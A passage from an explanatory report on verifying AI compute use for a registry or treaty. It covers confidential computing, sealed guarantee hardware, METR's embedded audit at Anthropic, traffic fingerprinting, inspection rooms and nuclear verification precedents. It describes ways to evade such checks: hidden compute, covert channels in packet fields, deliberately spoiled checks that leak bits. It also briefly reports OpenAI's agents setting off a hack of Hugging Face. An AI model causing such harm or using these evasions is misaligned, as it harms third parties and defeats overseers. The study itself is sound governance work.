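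It is easier to reduce the need to trust the cloud company. In June 2026, DigiCert, which issues security certificates, announced that it would independently verify machines in Google Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026). This adds a second check on Google's systems, but it does not remove the need to trust the chip maker, and DigiCert is also American.

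### The measured cost

Confidential computing slows a machine mainly because the chips have to encrypt what they send to one another and to the processor, while the arithmetic takes about as long as before. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with protection on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured inference was 1 to 3 percent slower with protection on.

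Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent because the chips exchange results at every step. For a model with 41 billion parameters, the time per step rose from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. The slowdown reached 24 percent when the same model used 8-bit numbers, which speed up the arithmetic, so encryption takes a larger share of the time.

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, which benefits if the performance loss looks small, but they also reported losses of 30 to 40 percent for inference with standard software. Much of that loss came from programs that wait for each small transfer to finish, and patches removed most of it.

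Other measurements of inference fall between these extremes. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4 to 8 percent on H100 chips, which shrank as the chips handled more text at once. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a bigger difference on a single H100 in Google Cloud. The chip produced about 18 percent more text per second without protection when running a 7-billion-parameter model, and 21 percent more with a 30-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues advise operators of similar systems to reserve 15 to 25 percent extra capacity. They did not trace the cause of the gap, so unpatched software may explain part of it.

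If the $86 million training run in the earlier example slowed by 10 to 13 percent, the extra chip time would cost about $9 million to $11 million, compared with the $4.3 billion estimated earlier for a cryptographic proof of the whole run. However, confidential training could cost more than this, because Asad and Grunseid used only one server. In confidential mode, data sent from a chip in one server to a chip in another has to go through both servers' processors, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. None of these studies measured how much that would slow a run on thousands of chips.

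Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of the chip, so the approved program would have to do the counting itself, without the detailed telemetry described earlier.

### Prototypes and commercial services

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a system for testing a model when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. A protected machine creates an encryption key and attests to it. The developer encrypts its weights with the key before sending them in, and the auditor does the same with the test, so neither can read the other's material. The machine runs the test and publishes a signed result in a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

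The Cambridge prototype was very slow because it ran on protected Amazon machines without AI chips. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an AI chip. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without protection and $0.12 on the AI chip. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which partly explains why it scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version. They expect that a version built on protected AI chips could have an overhead as low as fivefold.

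Chantasantitam and colleagues used such chips in a prototype that covers training as well as testing. It signs a record that links the hashes of the data, settings and architecture to the hash of the finished model. Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, so someone could alter a document on disk after the system had checked it. The prototype therefore hashes each document as the training code reads it. It multiplies the hashes together, so the result does not depend on the order of reading, and includes each document's position in its hash to expose any swaps.

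This added less than 11 percent overhead to common operations, on top of the overhead of confidential computing. The overhead was much higher for light work on data kept on disk. Calculating statistics on a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. Training suits the method better, since the chips spend far longer on each document. But the only model the researchers trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on frontier runs.

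*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a prototype for the regulatory sandboxes required by the EU AI Act, in which companies can test AI systems under supervision before selling them. The prototype checks each action of an AI agent against a list of permitted actions and blocks any that are not on it. It then signs a log that several regulators can verify separately, without seeing the model's weights. Attestation added less than 1 percent to the running time. A language model judges whether each action complies with privacy law, and the signatures prove which model was used but not that its judgments were correct.

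All three teams used models with public weights, so no real secret was at risk. They also needed fairly new hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a method for older AI chips that have no protected mode. A protected processor monitors training on the unprotected chips and produces evidence that the developer followed a declared rule, in this case adding random noise to protect the privacy of people in the data. Someone might adapt this method to count operations, but the unprotected chips would not hide the weights from the chips' owner.

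Companies have gone further than researchers in deploying the technology. Apple, Google and WhatsApp run private AI services on protected machines, according to Gloria Z. The user's device checks the attestation before it sends an encrypted request. A registrar would need much the same check, and paying customers give these companies a reason to improve it. However, the services are designed to show users that the company cannot read their messages, and they don't show a government how much computing the company has done.

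### Physical access and hidden work

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated protected environments of the kind now on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the industry generally considers sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of these products. Makers can issue updates for software flaws, and verifiers can then reject reports from machines that have not installed them. Hardware flaws are harder to fix. For example, if a cryptographic method built into a chip becomes unsafe, the owner may have to replace the chip.

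The industry's position makes sense for ordinary cloud computing, where the main physical threat is a dishonest employee, and locked cages and cameras help against that. It makes less sense for a registry, because the company under inspection may own the building. A provider that only rents out chips has little reason to attack them on a customer's behalf, but a developer that owns its chips has more reason to do so, and a government that wants to break a treaty has even more.

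The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, published Gloria Z's assessment of these problems. The assessment is one fellow's work and not necessarily the institute's view. Gloria Z considers current protections too vulnerable for verifying a treaty between hostile states, but thinks engineers could fix most of the security flaws. The problems without a settled solution are trusting the makers' keys and accounting for all of the computing.

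A machine's total computing is hard to account for because each attestation describes only one protected environment. The machine's owner could start a second environment, and neither environment's attestation would reveal the other. Gloria Z gives the example of a data center with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, that hides 1 percent of its capacity. At full speed, the hidden share would reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 116 days. At the 40 percent of top speed typical of large runs, it would take about 290 days.

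Surprise checks could help catch an operator that had swapped in another model. A registrar could have a chip perform a quick calculation with the weights of the model it is supposed to be running. The chip could finish in time only if the weights were already in its memory. These checks would not by themselves account for every operation.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed new hardware that would address both physical attacks and hidden work. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report. In the proposal, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles all data going in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

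The guarantee processors would count operations by issuing signed receipts. Suppose three devices contribute 2 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 operations to the same result. Another device could add up their receipts and issue a new one showing only that the result took fewer than 10^25 operations. The detailed receipts would never have to leave the data center. Receipts would accompany the results from chip to chip, from the random starting weights to the finished model.

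An operator could also use receipts to show that it had no hidden runs. It would collect receipts for everything its chips did, including idle time, and show that the total matched the data center's full capacity. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. It would work only for chips in these enclosures, so a government would still have to look for chips outside them. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that developers could bring in the results of computing done elsewhere by passing them off as training data, although they expect this problem can be solved.

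The devices could verify what happened or enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run above a limit. To make this acceptable to rival states, Petrie and colleagues want the designs to be open source and suggest that several governments might have to approve any change to the rules. They concede that some states could still see binding rules as violating their sovereignty.

The original idea was that chips would enforce rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues now think early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and that inspectors would need a list of owners and locations. Even this ambitious design would therefore require a registry covering the two lowest rungs of the ladder.

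### What exists and what is only a design

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review, rated the feasibility of 20 mechanisms. It considered commercial attestation a near-term basis for regulation, requiring engineering work but no fundamental research. It rated three others as less mature, meaning plausible but still in need of research and development: attestation of AI workloads to the standard a government would need, tamper-resistant counters in the chip, and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.

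The review also said that Nvidia's protection did not yet work across several AI chips. It now works across up to eight, a tiny fraction of the chips used in a frontier training run.

| Component | Status | Main gap for a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys and attestation in AI chips | On sale | Trust in the maker, and physical attacks |
| Encrypted links between AI chips | On sale for up to eight chips | Large runs use thousands |
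| Signed records of training | Prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues | Trained only a 124-million-parameter model |
| Signed results of tests and agents' actions | Prototypes by Schnabl and colleagues and Duddu and colleagues | Used only models with public weights |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | Design | Would need new or modified chips |
| Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures | Design | Would need new hardware and agreement on who sets the rules |

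Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are vulnerable to the kind of tampering described earlier. According to the review, they might be good enough for domestic rules with cooperative providers, but too weak against someone determined to cheat.

The review also argues that protection does not have to be perfect, because even a government with an excellent laboratory would struggle to break into thousands of chips one by one. It therefore recommends tamper-evident hardware, so that inspectors can detect an attack afterwards. It describes a back door inserted during design or manufacture as a greater concern, because that could affect every chip in a production run.

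The review cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new hardware mechanisms, which would then take another four years to come into wide use. Even if work had begun when the review appeared, the hardware would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034. For earlier systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest using existing confidential computing and guarding the machines with locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras.

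## Auditors, shared inspection facilities and network taps

A registrar could also let a few trusted people examine the secrets, while controlling what they take away. This approach needs no new chips, so it could start years before tamper-resistant counters become common. But these people may leak what they see, and the public has to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

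The closest recent example involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team's combined hours equaled roughly two and a half full-time jobs. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

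METR saw much more than a workload registry would collect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes METR's list, which includes training compute, test scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, staff numbers and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

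In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers.

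METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. His argument is plausible, although Anthropic also profits from keeping the details from its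 competitors.

A company's view of what must stay secret can also change quickly. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave compute and training information as examples of what the company could not publish. In early December, Anthropic published the upper limit on training compute described earlier. Agreements with auditors could therefore set a date for reviewing each redaction.

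An auditor can still correct a company's public account without publishing most of the data behind the correction, as METR did with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might be higher. According to Brinsa, METR read both versions, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

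The assessment also shows how much a voluntary auditor depends on the company it audits. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. This was the part most like a workload registry, and Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

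An earlier METR project gave companies even more control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, until participants approved the use of their non-public information, they could leave without public notice. A registrar with legal powers would not have to accept such terms, though it would face the constitutional limits on searches described earlier.

### What embedded auditors may see

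In October, Anthropic began giving METR continuing access under a separate arrangement. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

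Anthropic plans three levels of access for auditors. Those at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the auditors may challenge in public. METR is at the third level, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those at the second.

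Excluding customer data would be a problem for a registry. Anthropic can agree to show METR its own secrets, but a cloud company usually can't make that decision for the developers who rent its chips. An auditor who checked workloads at a cloud company would need the customers' consent or a law that overrode their contracts.

Auditors can also leak trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that AI companies feared embedded auditors might take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the auditors work, and barring auditors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would be hard to apply to whole auditing organizations, because METR has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI and few other organizations have its experience.

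An organization that holds several companies' secrets is a good target for hackers, as a registry would be. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for accessing public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

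The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The commitment comes from the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. The auditors assess whether a company's safety controls and monitoring work, but the companies do not have to use the same auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

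Reuters reported that the accord does not specify how auditors should conduct their reviews. The December announcement added deadlines but no known terms of access, so a company could apparently comply by hiring an auditor who sees very little and needs approval to publish. Nothing announced so far guarantees that auditors will see records of computing use.

Even an auditor with good access may see only what the company provides. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. An automatic record that the company could not edit would have made such gaps easier to find.

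### Fingerprinting a data center's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) proposes creating such a record by hashing all the data that enters or leaves a data center. A "secure gateway device" would sit on the cables between the AI chips and the outside world, just inside the point where the data center removes the encryption used on the internet. The registrar would receive the hashes, and the provider would keep the data. If the registrar later asked about a particular hash, the provider would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

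The device would make it hard for a provider to get the result of a hidden job out of the building, because every file that left would have a hash the provider might have to explain. The provider could still run the job and use the result inside the building, as in the earlier case of a hidden model that writes training text for a declared one.

A dishonest provider could try to hide information in fields of network packets whose exact values hardly matter, such as the number from which a connection starts counting. The device would overwrite these fields with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers, it could use them to send its own hidden messages, so both sides would commit to random values, reveal them, and combine them.

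The device must also not send the provider's secrets to the registrar, and the provider needs a way to check this. A passive splitter, which is essentially two glass fibers fused together, would give the provider a copy of everything the device sends. The provider could calculate the same hashes from its own records and confirm that the device had sent nothing else.

All this would require a large archive. A chatbot often sends its answer one token at a time, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the packaging around each token adds about 200 bytes. A service that sent a trillion tokens a day this way would have to store at least 200 terabytes a day before compression, unless it could regenerate the traffic exactly. The archive would hold customers' questions and answers, which some providers now promise to delete. Keeping them would create a new risk for customers, even if the registrar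 never saw the data.

The proposal assumes that guards or sensors ensure all traffic passes through the device. It does not cover undeclared data centers or data hidden in the content of messages, such as in needlessly precise temperature readings. Cankaya and colleagues expect developing a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their estimate excludes installation in working data centers.

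### One request through Cankaya's inspection system

The fingerprinting proposal leaves checking the data to others. In June, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) described how rival states might do it. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes.

Cankaya thinks rival states can't yet build a complex chip they would both trust. Researchers have shown, for example, that someone can plant an almost undetectable back door by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore brings a computer it trusts, and the only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones they can inspect.

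Suppose a chatbot answers a user's question, and the registrar later picks that exchange for checking. The main steps, and the ways a secret could escape, are as follows:

1. The question and answer cross a cable fitted with the registrar's tap, which hashes groups of packets without knowing where one message ends and the next begins. The tap can read the traffic, so it could try to send some of it out with the hashes. Its circuits therefore perform one fixed function, and the provider checks a copy of its output. The hashes would also need secret salts, or the registrar could test guesses about predictable messages.
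2. The hashes leave by optical fiber. The tap could hide a message in their timing or in subtle changes to the light. The provider's equipment removes it by turning the light into an electrical signal and back, and by sending the hashes in batches or at random times. The registrar's device gets a copy of the new signal to confirm that the provider has not changed the hashes.
3. The provider stores the exchange and writes a manifest that matches hashes to files. If the registrar sees the manifest, it learns what kinds of work the chips did and when, though not the content.
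4. The registrar sends its chosen hashes to an inspection room on the provider's site. The cable into the room could also carry secrets out, so the receiving end has a light detector but no laser.
5. The provider loads the exchange, the model and its settings into the room. Each side's computer checks the files against the hashes and runs the model again. The weights are most exposed here, because they are on the registrar's computer. That computer has no uncontrolled connection to the outside, and the design calls for wiping memory.
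6. Both computers decide whether the work followed the rules, such as using only an approved model. If they agree, a short result leaves through equipment like that in step 2. For a compliant exchange, it might contain only the hashes that the registrar asked about.

A provider that can't produce data matching the hashes fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, someone has to find out whether the provider lied or the equipment failed. If the two computers' outputs differ, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

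The last rule creates a small leak, because the registrar's computer could disagree on purpose. Cankaya counts each such fault as one bit of information, but the choice of which check to spoil can carry more. If the computer performs a million checks a day and spoils one, the choice carries about 20 bits. Ten spoiled checks could carry 200 bits, enough to describe a model's main dimensions. Copying a large model's weights this way would take hundreds of billions of faults. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, which would need to be very low to protect the architecture.

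Both sides should have to approve the registrar's questions as well as the form of the answers. The inspection computers would be programmable so that the registrar could examine old records with better software. A registrar that could ask anything might ask whether a model had more than 128 layers, then, if not, more than 64, and so on. Eight yes-or-no answers would be enough to find any number from 1 to 256.

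The design would also conflict with some existing privacy protections. If only a cloud customer has the key to its encrypted work, the provider can't supply the readable data and would fail the check. The customer would have to take part in the inspection, or the rules would have to exempt its work. An exemption would be an obvious way to hide a prohibited training run.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

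Even a perfect check of declared work would miss work that the provider did not declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats ruling out undeclared work as a separate goal. According to Cankaya and colleagues' summary of that paper's scheme, a verifier must establish that workloads are declared accurately and follow the rules, that declared chips did no other work, and that there are no undeclared chips.

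A provider can address undeclared work on known chips through compute accounting, which the sealed-enclosure design described earlier also uses. In the earlier example, a developer owns 30,000 chips and declares a 90-day training run on 20,000 of them. Its chips have 64.8 million chip-hours available in that period, of which the run uses 43.2 million. The developer would have to account for the other 21.6 million. Showing that the remaining chips served customers, ran small experiments or stood idle would rule out a second large run on them.

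The provider would therefore have to list every chip and the job it was doing in each period, including maintenance and idle time, rather than only its large training runs. A weather forecaster or a bank that rented a few chips would appear in the record too. The provider could give the registrar hashes of these entries and open only a random sample in the inspection room, so most customers' work would stay private. But the number of idle chips would still reveal how much business the provider had, which companies usually keep from competitors.

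Some error is unavoidable because chips fail and clocks drift apart. If the provider could leave 1 percent of its chip-hours unexplained, it could run about 9 × 10^23 unexplained operations in 90 days at the speed assumed earlier. This is less than a tenth of a 10^25 threshold, so a rule aimed at the largest runs could allow this much error.

A provider might hide more by exaggerating how long its declared work took. Suppose the chips in the declared run worked at 40 percent of their top speed, but the developer claimed 30 percent. The run would really have taken three quarters of the declared time, leaving time for more than 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations. Timing a sample of the work in the inspection room could expose this. But a developer's efficiency is a valuable secret, so the only result to leave the room should be whether the declared time was close to the measured one.

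None of this would find undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues also propose methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs, which may be more useful for finding a secret data center than anything installed in a known one.

### What exists and what it might cost

The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technical advances. It finds that some agreements would need only small changes to existing hardware, while others would require new equipment in or around selected data centers. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and stress that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the devices.

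The parts of the systems described here are at very different stages:

| Component | Status in December 2026 | Main gap for a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors with employee-like access | In use at Anthropic | No access to architecture or customer data |
| Optical splitters and one-way links | On sale | Both sides must be able to inspect them |
| Devices that clean hidden messages from traffic | Prototypes, in software since 2003 and on network switches since 2020 | Need to work alongside the taps at full speed |
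| Repeating a model's work exactly on different chips | Shown on several kinds of Nvidia chip | Must also work on each side's own hardware |
| Secure gateway device | Design | Needs a demonstration device |
| Inspection room with two sides' computers | Design | Needs a prototype and tests by hostile experts |

The cost of a full system is also uncertain. Cankaya's target is less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a data center with $1 billion of hardware, those limits would be $100 million and $10 million. They are based on what governments and companies might accept, not on estimates from a working system.

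Repeating the work could use up much of that budget. Both sides have to run every sampled job, so checking 0.5 percent of the work would take computing equal to about 1 percent of the data center's capacity. The inspection computers would then use most of the budget for the cheaper target, before any spending on taps, storage or guards.

### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked for decades on a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object a country plans to dismantle is a real nuclear warhead, but the country can't let the inspector learn the warhead's design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the object and shows only a pass or fail light.

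In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a device to Russian visitors. It checked six properties of a classified plutonium component, including whether the plutonium was above a minimum mass, without displaying the measurements. This showed that the method could work on a real weapon part, but the inspector still had to trust the electronics to report accurate results, and the host had to trust them not to store secrets.

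Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to avoid sensitive electronics in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. The inspector fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors, which count the neutrons that reach them. Those counts would reveal the warhead's shape, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a real warhead would add 300 at one detector and 650 at another, the host loads them with 700 and 350. With a real warhead, every detector then reads about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

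The host might try to load the detectors to match a fake warhead. The inspector therefore tests the object alongside a warhead known to be real, and randomly assigns a set of loaded detectors to each. A set prepared for the fake has an even chance of being used with the real warhead, which would expose the cheating. Repeating the test makes it very unlikely that the cheating will go unnoticed.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016), using detectors in which neutrons form bubbles, so the measurement did not depend on electronics. The system could detect whether two arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes were the same without revealing the arrangement. In *Experimental Demonstration of an Isotope-Sensitive Warhead Verification Technique* (2018), Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian instead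 used gamma rays and an "encryption foil" of secret composition to distinguish stand-ins for real and fake warheads.

These experiments are good evidence that a physical test can give a yes-or-no answer without revealing the details. But neither used a real warhead, and no treaty has yet relied on such a system to confirm that warheads are genuine. Cankaya finds the research on electronic devices discouraging, because three decades of work produced mutually trusted devices only for extremely simple tasks. This is the main reason the inspection room has two computers.

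AI inspectors would have a harder task than nuclear inspectors in most ways, but they would have one advantage. Digital files have exact hashes, so a provider can't swap one file for another unnoticed, whereas neutron counts vary by chance.

A warhead inspector compares each object with a known real one, but most AI workloads are new, so checking one means rerunning it in the inspection room and judging its purpose. Inspectors might check a few thousand warheads over several years, whereas Cankaya expects to screen millions of workloads a day, which gives tiny leaks many more chances to add up. A chip can also switch from an approved job to a prohibited one within seconds, while a warhead stays the same between inspections.

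A leak could also be worse, because someone who copies a model's weights needs only computers to run them, while someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory. Governments also negotiate the inspections of their own warheads themselves, whereas a cloud customer might have to rely on its provider or a government to negotiate the rules of the inspection room where its weights would be loaded.
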